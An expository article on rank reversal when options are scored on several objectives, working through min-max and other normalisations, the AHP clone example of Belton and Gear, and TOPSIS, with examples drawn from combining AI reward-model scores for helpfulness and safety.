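# Option-Set Dependence and Rank Reversal When AI Systems Combine Several Objectives

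## Scoring options on several objectives

Rank reversal is a change in the order of two options caused by adding, removing or altering a third. It can happen whenever someone scores options on several objectives and uses the options on hand to set the scales that make the scores addable. An *option* can be anything under comparison, such as a candidate answer from a language model, a model on a leaderboard, a product or an action. The *option set* is the group of options compared on one occasion. An *objective* is something that matters about an option, such as how helpful or how safe an answer is. Decision analysts, who have argued about rank reversal since 1983, call an objective a criterion.

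AI developers routinely combine objectives. *C2* (2026), a method for training reward models (models that score answers), adds three reward components with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which its developers chose by performance on 500 held-out examples. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns several scores into one ranking or choice, and the usual one is a weighted sum like this.

### Why raw scores do not add

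Suppose an AI system scores three candidate answers to the same prompt. Answer A scores 8 for helpfulness and 60 for safety, B scores 5 and 80, and C scores 0 and 70. Adding the raw scores puts B first with 85, then C with 70 and A with 68. If the safety scores are instead written as fractions of 100 (0.6, 0.8 and 0.7), the totals become 8.6 for A, 5.8 for B and 0.7 for C. A moves from last to first, even though the answers are the same.

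Using a shared unit doesn't solve this problem. The European Commission (2023), in training slides on building composite indicators, gives the example of national income per head and research funding per head. Both are measured in euros, but income varies by much larger amounts and would dominate any simple sum of the two.

Scores from different reward models often lack even a shared unit. For the language model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a helpfulness scorer on pairs of answers and a safety scorer on single answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". This training doesn't establish how many points from one scorer equal a point from the other. DeepSeek avoided the problem by assigning each query to one of the two datasets and using only that dataset's reward. A developer who wants to combine both scores for the same answer has to rescale them.

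### The weighted sum and its normalisations

Rescaling the scores on each objective so that they can be added is *normalisation*. After it comes the weighted sum, which Mukhametzyanov and Zulkarnay (2026), in *Data inversion in MCDM problems*, describe as one of the simplest and most widely used ways to aggregate. Write x for an option's raw score on an objective, r for its normalised score, and w for the *weight*, the number that expresses the objective's importance. Then

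total = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … , with one term for each objective.

The common normalisations differ in what they take from the option set. In the formulas below, higher raw scores are better, and n is the number of options.

| Normalisation | Formula for r | What it takes from the set |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (x − min) / (max − min) | the worst and best scores |
| Z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | the average and the spread |
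| Divide-by-sum | x / sum | the total of all scores |
| Divide-by-maximum | x / max | the best score |
| Rank-based | (n − rank) / (n − 1), where the best has rank 1 | the order of the options |

Min-max normalisation gives the worst option in the set a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. Z-scores set the average to 0. Divide-by-sum gives every objective the same average score, so no objective contributes more than another just because its numbers are bigger. In *Goal Inversion in Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, Mukhametzyanov (2025) writes that normalisation should ideally give no objective priority over the rest, but that this is impossible. Each objective gets its own scale, and the scales compress some objectives more than others.

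### One more answer

The helpfulness scores of A, B and C run from 0 to 8, and their safety scores from 60 to 80. With min-max normalisation and weights of 0.5 each, B has the highest combined score by a wide margin. The option set then gains a fourth answer, D, which scores 6 for helpfulness and 0 for safety.

| Answer | Raw scores | Normalised, without D | Total | Normalised, with D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
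| A | (8, 60) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 0.75) | 0.875 |
| B | (5, 80) | (0.625, 1) | 0.8125 | (0.625, 1) | 0.8125 |
| C | (0, 70) | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | (0, 0.875) | 0.4375 |
| D | (6, 0) | | | (0.75, 0) | 0.375 |

A now beats B. D finishes last, and there is no reason to pick it because A is better on both objectives. D is a *dominated option*, meaning that another option matches or beats it on every objective and beats it on at least one. Adding D only lowers the bottom of the safety scale from 60 to 0. A's safety score, which was the worst in the set and counted for nothing, is now three quarters of the way up the scale.

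### The ratio of the scales

To see exactly when this happens, subtract one total from the other. Let a and b be the raw scores of A and B on an objective, and let s be the scale, meaning whatever the normalisation divides by: the range for min-max, the standard deviation for z-scores. The minimum or mean that some methods subtract first is the same for both options, so it cancels:

total(A) − total(B) = w₁(a₁ − b₁)/s₁ + w₂(a₂ − b₂)/s₂ + …

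Adding D can change the scales, but not the weights or the raw differences. A weight divided by its scale, w/s, is the *effective weight*, the amount that one raw point adds to the total. Both stated weights are 0.5 throughout. Before D is added, a helpfulness point adds 0.5/8 = 0.0625 and a safety point adds 0.5/20 = 0.025, so one point of helpfulness offsets 2.5 points of safety. D widens the safety range to 80, so a safety point adds only 0.00625 and one point of helpfulness offsets 10 points of safety. A is 3 points more helpful than B and 20 points less safe. Its extra helpfulness offsets 7.5 safety points before D is added, so B scores higher, and 30 afterwards, so A scores higher.

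For two objectives the condition takes one line. If A is ahead by d₁ on the first and behind by d₂ on the second, A leads exactly when

s₂/s₁ > (w₂d₂)/(w₁d₁).

Here the right-hand side is 20/3, or about 6.67, so A leads once the safety range exceeds 6.67 times the helpfulness range. Adding D raises the ratio of the two ranges from 2.5 to 10, which puts A ahead of B. With the helpfulness range at 8, the safety range must exceed 53.3 for A to lead, so B would have stayed in front if D's safety score had been above 26.7.

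If the scales stay fixed when the option set changes, no term in the gap changes, so a new option cannot reverse A and B. Developers can fix the bounds in advance, but *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that they must then know each reward's range beforehand, and Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026) note in *TOPSIS-RAD* that a new option may fall outside it. Multiplying every scale by the same factor cannot reverse A and B either, because the gap changes size but keeps its sign. The same is true of rescaling the finished totals, for example into shares of 100. D reverses A and B by stretching one objective's scale more than another's. When one option dominates another, no term in their gap favors the dominated option, so reversals can occur only in pairs that involve a trade-off.

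Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, proves the min-max version of this. Changing the option set multiplies the gap between any two surviving options on each objective by that objective's old range divided by its new range. This factor is always positive, so the order on a single objective never changes, and the totals can reverse only if the factors differ between objectives. Edalatpanah counts a strict reversal only when the gap between totals changes sign, which excludes moves into or out of a tie.

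Edalatpanah also tested this on an invented table of eight suppliers and five criteria. Deleting any one supplier changed the range of at least one criterion, but five of the eight deletions reversed no pairs. Adding a ninth supplier, worse than the others on all five criteria, reversed three pairs under Edalatpanah's nonlinear scoring rule. A plain weighted sum of the same normalised scores keeps the original eight in order, because the ninth supplier widens the five ranges by fairly similar amounts (the old ranges are between 80% and 91% of the new ones). Under a weighted sum, adding a dominated option, even a very bad one, reverses a pair only if it widens the ranges unevenly and the pair's scores are close enough for the change in the ratios between ranges to matter.

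An added option can reverse the ranking of two others even when it is not a losing option itself. In *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS*, Shyur and Shih (2024) took a textbook problem of choosing a fighter aircraft by speed, ferry range and payload. In one of their calculations, which amounts to an equal-weight min-max sum, the second aircraft had the best speed and range and led the fourth by 2.00 to 1.49. They then added a fifth aircraft and raised its ferry range step by step. When it reached double the previous best, the fourth aircraft passed the second, 1.3150 to 1.3077, because the longer range scale had shrunk the second aircraft's main advantage, its lead in range, to under a third of its former size. By the gap formula, the two scores cross when the fifth aircraft's range is about 1.96 times the previous best.

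### Two options, and other formulas

C is also a dominated option, because B beats it on both objectives. Without C and D, the ranges shrink to the differences between A and B, which are 3 for helpfulness and 20 for safety. A's normalised scores are then (1, 0) and B's are (0, 1), so they tie at equal weights. They would tie whatever their raw scores, as long as each was ahead on one objective. So B's original lead came entirely from C, which stretched the helpfulness scale, just as A's later lead came from D.

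The same tie could arise in AI development. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) describes a method for choosing among checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The method admits only checkpoints that are accurate enough, then applies min-max scaling to their reliability scores, so moving the accuracy threshold changes both the candidates and the scale. The paper discusses a hypothetical edge case with two eligible checkpoints and two measures that rank them in opposite order, where the exact formula gives a tie. The method adds a constant of 10⁻¹² to each range in the denominator, and this constant can then determine which checkpoint is selected.

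Dominated options can be removed before normalising, as *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) does when choosing privacy settings for a video-surveillance system. In the example, this filter would remove D, but it would also remove C and leave the tie. It also keeps extreme options that no other option dominates. An answer scoring (9, 0) would pass the filter, widen the safety range to 80, and put A in the lead.

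Switching formulas changes which newcomers matter. The same four answers, again with equal weights, give the following.

| Normalisation | Safety scale ÷ helpfulness scale, without D | With D | Leader of A and B, without D → with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 2.5 | 10 | B → A |
| Z-score | 2.5 | 10.6 | B → A |
| Divide-by-sum | 16.2 | 11.1 | A → A |
| Divide-by-maximum | 10 | 10 | A → A |
| Rank-based | no scale | no scale | B → tie |

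The methods therefore disagree about the winner even before D is added. *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (2026) also reports that min-max and z-score totals ranked the options differently in both of its datasets. It favors z-scores on the grounds that they give a unique and consistent ranking. This can be true only for a fixed option set, because adding D reverses the order of A and B under z-scores as well.

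Under divide-by-maximum, a new option can reorder the existing ones only if it sets a new best score, which a dominated option cannot do. For example, adding an answer that scores (16, 10) to the original three lowers the ratio from 10 to 5, below the 6.67 required for A to rank first. B then ranks first, and the new answer ranks third.

Ranks work differently because they ignore how far apart the scores are. The rank gap between A and B on an objective is one plus the number of options that score between them. D's helpfulness score of 6 is between A's 8 and B's 5, so adding D widens A's lead on helpfulness by one place. D scores below both on safety, so the gap there stays the same. This ties A and B overall, and adding a second answer like D, scoring (7, 10), would put A ahead.

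A *clone* is an exact or near copy of an option already in the set. Adding an exact clone doesn't change the minimum or maximum, so it doesn't affect min-max or divide-by-maximum scores, but it can change the ranking under divide-by-sum. With divide-by-sum, A leads B when the set contains one, two or three copies of D, but a fourth copy lowers the ratio to 5.7 and puts B ahead.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

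All these examples violate *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that the order of two options should depend only on how those two score. The name is most familiar from voting theory, where Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a set of conditions that includes a version of this principle. Arrow's version keeps the options fixed and varies the preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that, under this condition, people's preferences between two alternatives must settle the collective comparison of that pair. Min-max also fails this kind of test. If all four answers stay in the set and D's safety score falls from 50 to 0, A and B change places even though their own scores stay the same.

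The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a version of independence for probabilistic choice, in which the ratio between the chances of choosing A and choosing B should not depend on what else is available. Suppose a traveller takes the car half the time and the red bus half the time, and then a blue bus is added that is identical except for its paint. Luce's rule keeps the car and the red bus equally likely, so if the two buses are also equally likely, each of the three options gets a third. The car's share falls from a half to a third even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour, so a chooser who violates independence isn't always making a mistake.

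*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) defines *rank reversal* in terms of changes that ought to be irrelevant to behaviour. Defenders of rank reversal use this kind of case to argue that some of those changes are relevant. The paper cites Saaty and Vargas, who argued that a new set of alternatives may legitimately change the context of the decision.

They have a point, which D can illustrate. Suppose the person choosing has no idea what a safety score of 60 means. If all the answers score between 60 and 80, 60 looks like the bottom of the scale. D's zero shows how much worse an answer can be, which makes 60 look more respectable. The person might then reasonably decide that 20 points of safety matter less than they had seemed to, in which case D has provided real information about A and B.

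But min-max makes the same adjustment whether or not the chooser has learned anything from D. If the score has a known meaning, such as the percentage of expert reviewers who would pass the answer, the chooser learns nothing about the other answers from D, yet min-max still cuts the effective weight of safety to a quarter. If D is then removed, someone who had learned from it that 60 is a respectable score would still prefer A, whereas min-max would rank B first again. The formula therefore can't be tracking what the chooser has learned, and anyone who defends a particular reversal by appealing to context must first show that the added option was informative.

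Whether a list of options carries useful information is partly an empirical question. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Jev has a single objective, choosing the right label, so the results don't involve normalisation across objectives. They compared the odds of the correct label against its strongest rival before and after adding a third option. Adding a news topic to a list of customer-service requests shifted the log-odds by a root-mean-square 0.20 to 0.23, even though the topic drew at most 0.1% of the probability. This effect was small but real, compared with run-to-run noise of 0.15 to 0.17. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer, in effect a clone, shifted the log-odds by 0.43 to 0.52.

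Rajput and colleagues then asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, so that its score no longer depended on the rest of the list. Picking the option with the highest score gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than showing Jev the whole list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69%, against 85% for the list. Seeing the other options apparently helped, although the change in the form of the question may account for some of the loss. However, padding the list to 255 options with labels from unrelated subjects lowered Jev's accuracy from 85% to 81%.

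## The analytic hierarchy process: a duplicate option changes the winner

The dispute over rank reversal began with the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book. Banks, manufacturers and project managers have used it since. Saaty designed it for objectives that have no natural unit, such as comfort or reputation. For each such objective, users judge how many times better one option is than another, rather than giving each option a score.

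### From comparisons to priorities

The decision-maker compares the options two at a time on each objective. A judgement of 1 means the two are equal, while 3, 5, 7 and 9 mean that one is moderately, strongly, very strongly or extremely better. Suppose that on some objective B is 9 times as good as A and 9 times as good as C, while A and C are equal. Setting A's score to 1 gives A, B and C scores of 1, 9 and 1. Dividing each score by their sum, 11, gives 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11, which Saaty calls *priorities*. The priorities add up to 1 on every objective.

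Real judgements are rarely this consistent. Someone may call A twice as good as B, B twice as good as C, and A only three times as good as C. No set of scores matches all three judgements, so Saaty uses the principal eigenvector of the table of judgements. Each option's priority is then proportional to a weighted sum of all the options' priorities, where the weights are how many times as good it was judged to be as each option. For A, this sum is A's own priority plus twice B's plus three times C's. When the judgements are consistent, the eigenvector gives the same priorities as the simple division.

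The person compares the objectives in the same way to get their weights. AHP then adds up each option's weighted priorities, so when the judgements are consistent, it is a weighted sum with divide-by-sum normalisation.

### Adding a second B

Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, gave an example of what this can lead to, using three equally weighted objectives and three options. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *A Critical Review of Popular Multi-Criteria Decision Making Methodlogies*, reproduce the example with the fractions used to calculate the totals below.

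| Option | Scores | Priorities on the three objectives | Total | Priorities with a clone of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 9, 8) | 1/11, 9/11, 8/18 | 0.451 | 1/20, 9/12, 8/27 | 0.365 |
| B | (9, 1, 9) | 9/11, 1/11, 9/18 | 0.470 | 9/20, 1/12, 9/27 | 0.289 |
| C | (1, 1, 1) | 1/11, 1/11, 1/18 | 0.079 | 1/20, 1/12, 1/27 | 0.057 |
| Clone of B | (9, 1, 9) | | | 9/20, 1/12, 9/27 | 0.289 |

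B wins at first, but A wins once a copy of B is added. The copy adds 9, 1 and 9 to the three sums, which rise from 11, 11 and 18 to 20, 12 and 27. Before the copy is added, B's 8-point lead on the first objective contributes 8/11 and exactly cancels A's 8-point lead on the second, so B wins because of its one-point lead on the third. Afterward, B's lead on the first objective shrinks to 8/20, or 0.4, while A's lead on the second shrinks only to 8/12, or 0.667, which is enough for A to win.

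Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas objected to the example because the fourth option was an exact copy. James Dyer replied with a near copy scoring (8, 1, 8), which still puts A ahead of B, by 0.370 to 0.301. Peng, Liu and Wu, in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2025), point out that the example needs a judgement of 9/8, which isn't on Saaty's scale of whole numbers and their reciprocals. Rounding it to 1 makes A and B tie before the copy is added, and they conclude that no reversal occurs. But adding the copy then breaks the tie in A's favour, by 0.373 to 0.284, which is no easier to justify than a reversal.

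Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, argues that priorities are only estimates from imprecise judgements, so examples that treat them as exact prove nothing. B's original lead of 0.019 could be noise, but the reversal can also occur with a larger lead. If A scores 4 on the third objective instead of 8, B starts ahead by 0.517 to 0.398, and adding the clone still puts A ahead, by 0.325 to 0.308.

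### Dividing by the best score

Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the best score on that objective, instead of by the sum of the scores. In their example, the best score on each of the three objectives is 9 with or without the clone, so B leads A by 0.704 to 0.667 in both cases.

This repair works for clones because they can't set a new best score. Saaty and Vargas (1984), in *The legitimacy of rank reversal*, answered with a counterexample in which the ranking still changes. Peng and colleagues reproduce an example of this that Belton and Gear discussed in their 1985 reply. Scaled to whole numbers, the scores are (4, 7, 6) for A and (8, 6, 2) for B. With equal weights and division by the best score, A leads B by 0.833 to 0.730. A third option, C, is then added with scores of (8, 7, 12). It matches the best existing score on the first two objectives and doubles the best on the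 third, which halves the value of A's lead over B there. C now ranks first, and B passes A by 0.675 to 0.667.

Belton and Gear replied that the weights should have changed too. They said that if the best score on the third objective doubles, its weight must double as well, so that a point is worth as much as before. This keeps the effective weights and the ratio of A's total to B's constant.

Peng and colleagues claim that even this fails. They start with equal weights and A as the only option, then add B and C, and find that B beats A. When they start with equal weights and only B, they find that A beats B. But the rankings differ because the two calculations start from different stated trade-offs. Equal weights mean that A's scores of 4, 7 and 6 are equally valuable when A is the only option, but that B's scores of 8, 6 and 2 are equally valuable when B is the only option.

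### What a weight refers to

In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) called the method's rankings "arbitrary". He blamed the method's assumption that people can weight the objectives without considering the options being compared.

An example in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991) shows why this assumption fails. A buyer values each house by adding up the worth of its location, size and condition.

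| House | Location | Size | Condition | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 8 | 30 |

In house A location is worth four times as much as size, but in house B size is worth two and a half times as much as location. How much more important location is than size therefore depends on which houses are being compared. If only A and B are for sale, the values in the three columns add up to 24, 15 and 6, and AHP with weights in these proportions correctly gives A twice B's priority. Adding C without changing the weights gives A 0.388, C 0.358 and B 0.254, so A ranks above C even though they are worth the same. With C included, the column totals are 44, 17 and 14, and weights in those proportions correctly give A and C 0.4 each and B 0.2.

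Schoner quotes Harker and Vargas as accepting that the standard method needs weights that don't depend on the options. When the weights do depend on the options, Harker and Vargas recommend the supermatrix, a more elaborate version that lets the options influence the weights. Schoner agrees that the supermatrix values the houses correctly. But he points out that the standard method's requirement would be met only if location, size and condition made up the same proportions of every house's value. A single objective would then be enough to rank the houses.

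The same correction works on Belton and Gear's example. Increasing each weight in proportion to its sum keeps B ahead of A after cloning, by 0.320 to 0.307. Shin and colleagues get the same result by still dividing by the original sums of 11, 11 and 18.

However, keeping the old divisors makes the winner depend on which options were on the list at the start. Suppose the clone had been there from the start. With equal weights, A would lead, and it would still lead if the clone were deleted and the divisors stayed at 20, 12 and 27. Yet B wins in the original example, which has the same remaining options and judgements. Fixed divisors stop the ranking from changing but don't show which ranking was right. That depends on what the person meant by calling the objectives equally important, and the only way to find out is to ask about particular amounts, such as whether 8 points on the first objective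 are worth 8 on the second.

Multiplying scores instead of adding them avoids the problem of divisors. With equal weights, B's product is 9 × 1 × 9 = 81 and A's is 1 × 9 × 8 = 72. Any divisor shrinks both products by the same factor, so adding a new option cannot reverse their order. In *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) reasonably object that multiplication gives wrong answers where the true total is a sum. If both objectives are amounts of money, for example, $1 plus $9 is worth more than $4 plus $5, but multiplication ranks the second pair higher, 20 to 9.

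### Should the ranking respond to what else is available?

Saaty didn't regard reversals as a defect. In *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, he argues that people's idea of a good option comes from the other options they know, so a method built on comparisons should respond when those options change. Harker and Vargas defended the method on similar grounds in their 1990 *Reply to "Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process" by J. S. Dyer*.

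Saaty's favourite illustration is a story from the psychologists Ruth Corbin and Anthony Marley. A woman slightly prefers one of two hats, then learns that the shop has more copies of the one she prefers. She buys the other because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. If she were buying a computer, the extra copies wouldn't bother her. Saaty concludes that the number of copies can matter in some decisions and not in others, and that no axiom should exclude this effect.

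Ernest Forman and Saul Gass asked in 2001 whether we should forbid a method because it allows reversals, when some reversals are reasonable. Zalkind (2008), in *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies*, answers by separating the reasonable cases from the rest. One of his examples comes from Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon because he doesn't trust the kitchen with steak. The waiter then mentions that frogs' legs and snails are also available. The diner hates both, but he takes them as a sign of a good kitchen and switches to steak. Zalkind calls a reversal justified when the new option leads people to revise their judgements like this. He calls it unjustified when people have the chance to revise their judgements and change nothing, but the method reverses the ranking anyway.

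By this test Belton and Gear's reversal is unjustified, because every judgement about A, B and C stays the same. The hat story doesn't justify it either. Schoner answers that if the woman cares about rarity, it should be one of her objectives. Saaty himself treats it as one in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, where he gives style a weight of 0.4 and rarity 0.6. The preferred hat leads by 0.6 to 0.4 while both hats are equally rare. Once it has a copy, the other hat counts as six times as rare and wins by 0.507 to 0.246. The reversal comes from a changed judgement about rarity, and it would also happen if scores were divided by the best score.

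Saaty and colleagues object that an objective such as rarity makes each option's score depend on the other options. This dependence is limited to that one objective and to people who care about it, and the rest of the comparison can stay fixed.

Dividing by the sum does not work even as a rough allowance for rarity, because such an allowance would never improve an option's position when the option is copied, and dividing by the sum sometimes does. Take two equally weighted objectives and the options A = (5, 1), B = (4, 2) and C = (1, 8). C wins, and A is second, ahead of B by 0.295 to 0.291. Adding a clone of B puts B ahead of A, by 0.220 to 0.217. The clone raises the first sum from 10 to 14 and the second only from 11 to 13, so it shrinks the normalized scores more on the first objective, where A leads B. Whether a clone helps or harms its original depends on how the scores are spread,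 not on whether anyone values rarity.

Saaty also defends AHP as a description of how people actually choose, citing a marketing trick. Customers prefer a $150 product to a similar but better one at $300, until the seller adds a third at $1,000. The $300 product then looks like good value, and customers switch to it. Saaty's own AHP calculation shows the opposite effect. Product A is better than B on quality but worse on price, and leads by 0.542 to 0.458. When he adds a product with A's quality and an even worse price, B leads A by 0.379 to 0.338. Even if the calculation did match customers' behavior, someone who wants help with a decision may not want a method that is susceptible to the same tricks.

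A better case for reversal, which Saaty credits to Forman, involves a company that values Jack above Susan because only he has computer skills. The company then hires John, who has weaker computer skills than Jack. Susan becomes more valuable than Jack because the company no longer depends on him for computing. This reversal is reasonable, but only because the company has hired John. If he were just another candidate, it would need Jack's skills as much as before. In Belton and Gear's example, the clone is only an available option that nobody has acquired, so the same justification doesn't apply.

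### Two modes

AHP's defenders eventually offered both behaviours. The *distributive mode* divides each score by the sum of the scores and lets ranks change, while the *ideal mode* divides by the best score. Saaty and colleagues recommend the distributive mode when uniqueness matters and the ideal mode when it doesn't, and report that all the software they know of implements the ideal mode. They say the two modes usually agree unless the list contains copies or near copies, when the distributive mode "always reverses rank". That is too strong, since adding a duplicate of C to Belton and Gear's example leaves B ahead of A, by 0.436 to 0.418.

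The ideal mode preserves ranks only if the standard for each objective stays fixed when options are added. In another of Saaty's examples, A is three times as good as B on efficiency, B is twice as good as A on cost, and the two objectives have equal weight. A leads by 0.75 to 0.667 in the ideal mode. Adding C, which is twice as efficient as A but poor on cost, and recalculating puts B ahead of A by 0.583 to 0.5. The ranking reverses in both modes here, and every judgement is a whole number or its reciprocal, so Peng and colleagues' complaint about 9/8 doesn't apply. To prevent the reversal, Saaty keeps A as the standard for efficiency and lets C score 2 while A scores 1. A and B keep their old totals and C gets 1.06. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* lists the ideal mode among the normalisations that don't depend on the option set, but this is true only with a fixed standard.

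Someone still has to choose the mode. Saaty suggests preserving ranks when many options arrive that the decision-maker doesn't control, such as university applicants or hospital patients, because people expect fairness in those settings. He thinks it's reasonable to let ranks change when the decision-maker chooses the options. Schoner finds this unsatisfactory. A committee that compares applicants with one another might reorder Monday's applicants when Tuesday's applications arrive, which wouldn't happen if it ranked them against fixed standards. The choice of technique would then determine whether some students are accepted, although AHP treats both techniques as legitimate. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that reversals don't invalidate the method but make it necessary to identify the situations it suits.

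With two modes to choose from, users at least have to say whether copies matter. But the distributive mode is a poor choice for users who think copies matter, since it can reward an option for having a copy. Scoring options against a fixed standard works for both the hats and the computers, if rarity is added as an explicit objective when someone cares about it.

### Removing an objective on which everything ties

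The ranking can also change when the list of options stays the same. In 2002 J. S. Finan and W. J. Hurley found that deleting an objective on which all the options tie can reverse the options' ranking. In *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004) work through Finan and Hurley's example, which has two main objectives. The first has a weight of 0.55 and three sub-objectives, and the second has a weight of 0.45 and two sub-objectives.

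| Sub-objective | A's priority | B's priority | Weight | Weight after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | deleted |
| 1b | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.275 |
| 1c | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.275 |
| 2a | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 2b | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

B leads by 0.523 to 0.477. Deleting sub-objective 1a, on which A and B score equally, puts A ahead by 0.51 to 0.49. The weights within each group must add up to the group's total, so all of 1a's 0.33 weight goes to 1b and 1c, where A is ahead on balance.

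If the deleted weight is instead shared among all four remaining sub-objectives in proportion to their weights, B stays ahead, by 0.534 to 0.466. Wedley and Wijnmalen prove that this method always preserves the ranking, because a tied objective adds nothing to the gap between two options and the other weights all grow by the same factor.

Saaty and colleagues reply that Finan and Hurley were wrong to recalculate the weights and should have kept the tied objective. Keeping it does prevent the reversal, but it also means accepting that the weight of 0.55 applied to a group that included 1a and can't be carried over to a smaller group.

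### Making every preference stronger

*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, from December 2025, describes a reversal in which neither the options nor the objectives change. NASA asked astronauts to compare 20 possible features of its planned Gateway space station in pairs. The astronauts said only which feature mattered more, or that the two were equal. NASA then turned each preference into a ratio of 2 and each tie into a ratio of 1. The paper takes six of the features and varies the ratio used for a preference, while keeping the astronauts' answers the same. At a ratio of 2, trash removal ranks just above a room table, with priorities of 0.163 and 0.161. At a ratio of 6, the table ranks higher, with 0.146 to trash removal's 0.137.

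This happens because the judgements are inconsistent, and raising every ratio to the same power changes the eigenvector's entries unevenly. Ranking the options by the geometric mean of their ratios removes the problem, because each mean is raised to that same power and their order doesn't change.

The paper presented this as a new kind of reversal. In a July 2026 follow-up, *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices*, Calvo and Mazurek acknowledge that researchers had shown the effect in 1993. They also measure how often it occurs, using 5,000 random sets of judgements for each number of options and raising the ratio from 2 to each whole number up to 9. At least one of these changes altered the eigenvector ranking in 5% of cases with four options and 94.5% with nine. The winner changed much less often, in 15.5% of cases with nine options. Saaty's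 usual check for inconsistency gave little protection, since 94.2% of the nine-option sets that passed it still had a reversal. These rates are probably higher than in real decisions, because they count any change of order and come from random judgements, whereas people's answers tend to be more consistent.

The 2025 paper describes rank reversal as a structural property of many methods that doesn't by itself show a method is flawed, and calls for identifying which reversals are artefacts. The geometric mean eliminates reversals that come from the strength assigned to preferences, but not the one in Belton and Gear's example. The judgements in that example are perfectly consistent, so the geometric mean and the eigenvector give identical priorities, and adding a clone of B still makes A the winner.

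## TOPSIS and the audit of published rankings

AHP builds its rankings from people's comparisons. The Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution (TOPSIS), which Ching-Lai Hwang and Kwangsun Yoon published in 1981, starts from scores instead. It ranks options by how close they are to the best scores among the available options and how far they are from the worst.

### Ranking by distance

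Shyur and Shih describe TOPSIS in seven steps, which come down to five operations:

1. Normalise the scores. The original method divides each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores on that objective, which is known as vector normalisation.
2. Multiply each normalised score by its weight.
3. Take the best value present on each objective. Together these values form the best point. The worst values form the worst point. Usually no option sits at either.
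4. Measure each option's straight-line distance to the best point, d⁺, and to the worst point, d⁻.
5. Rank the options by relative closeness, d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻), which is 1 at the best point and 0 at the worst.

The option set determines both the scales in step 1 and the two reference points in step 3. A weighted sum has only the first of these weaknesses.

The four answers from the first section show both effects. Their raw scores for helpfulness and safety are (8, 60) for A, (5, 80) for B, (0, 70) for C and (6, 0) for D. Equal weights shrink every distance by the same factor, so the table omits them.

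| Answer | Normalised, without D | Closeness | Normalised, with D | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.848, 0.492) | 0.838 | (0.716, 0.492) | 0.841 |
| B | (0.530, 0.655) | 0.636 | (0.447, 0.655) | 0.747 |
| C | (0, 0.573) | 0.088 | (0, 0.573) | 0.443 |
| D | | | (0.537, 0) | 0.441 |

A stays ahead of B, but its lead falls from 0.20 to 0.09. D's helpfulness score of 6 enlarges the sum of squares and so shrinks the other helpfulness scores by 16%. Its safety score of 0 adds nothing to the sum for safety, but it lowers the worst safety score from A's 60 to 0. Lowering the worst safety score would by itself cut A's lead to 0.13, while shrinking the helpfulness scores would by itself cut it only to 0.17.

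B gains from the new worst point because TOPSIS measures straight-line distance. Once the worst safety score is 0, A and B are both much further from the worst point on safety. A was already far from it on helpfulness, so the extra safety distance adds less to A's total distance than to B's, which was shorter.

Under a min-max weighted sum, adding D had the opposite effect, putting A ahead. TOPSIS does the same if min-max replaces vector normalisation in the first step. B then leads A by 0.76 to 0.50 without D, and A leads B by 0.83 to 0.76 with it. Whether D reverses the pair, and which of the two it helps, therefore depends on a choice of formula unrelated to the answers.

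### When a new option sets a new best score

Shih, Shyur and Hu (2026), in *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS*, use the fighter-aircraft problem from the first section. They divide each score by the best score for that objective and weight the three objectives equally. The third aircraft leads the fourth by 0.3800 to 0.3776. They then add a fifth aircraft that matches the best existing range and payload, and the original four keep their order. But as they raise the fifth aircraft's range, the fourth overtakes the third. They report the reversal once that range exceeds 1.2 times the previous best, though their formulas already produce it at about 1.13 times. The reversal happens because the third aircraft has a longer range than the fourth, and dividing by a larger best range shrinks that advantage.

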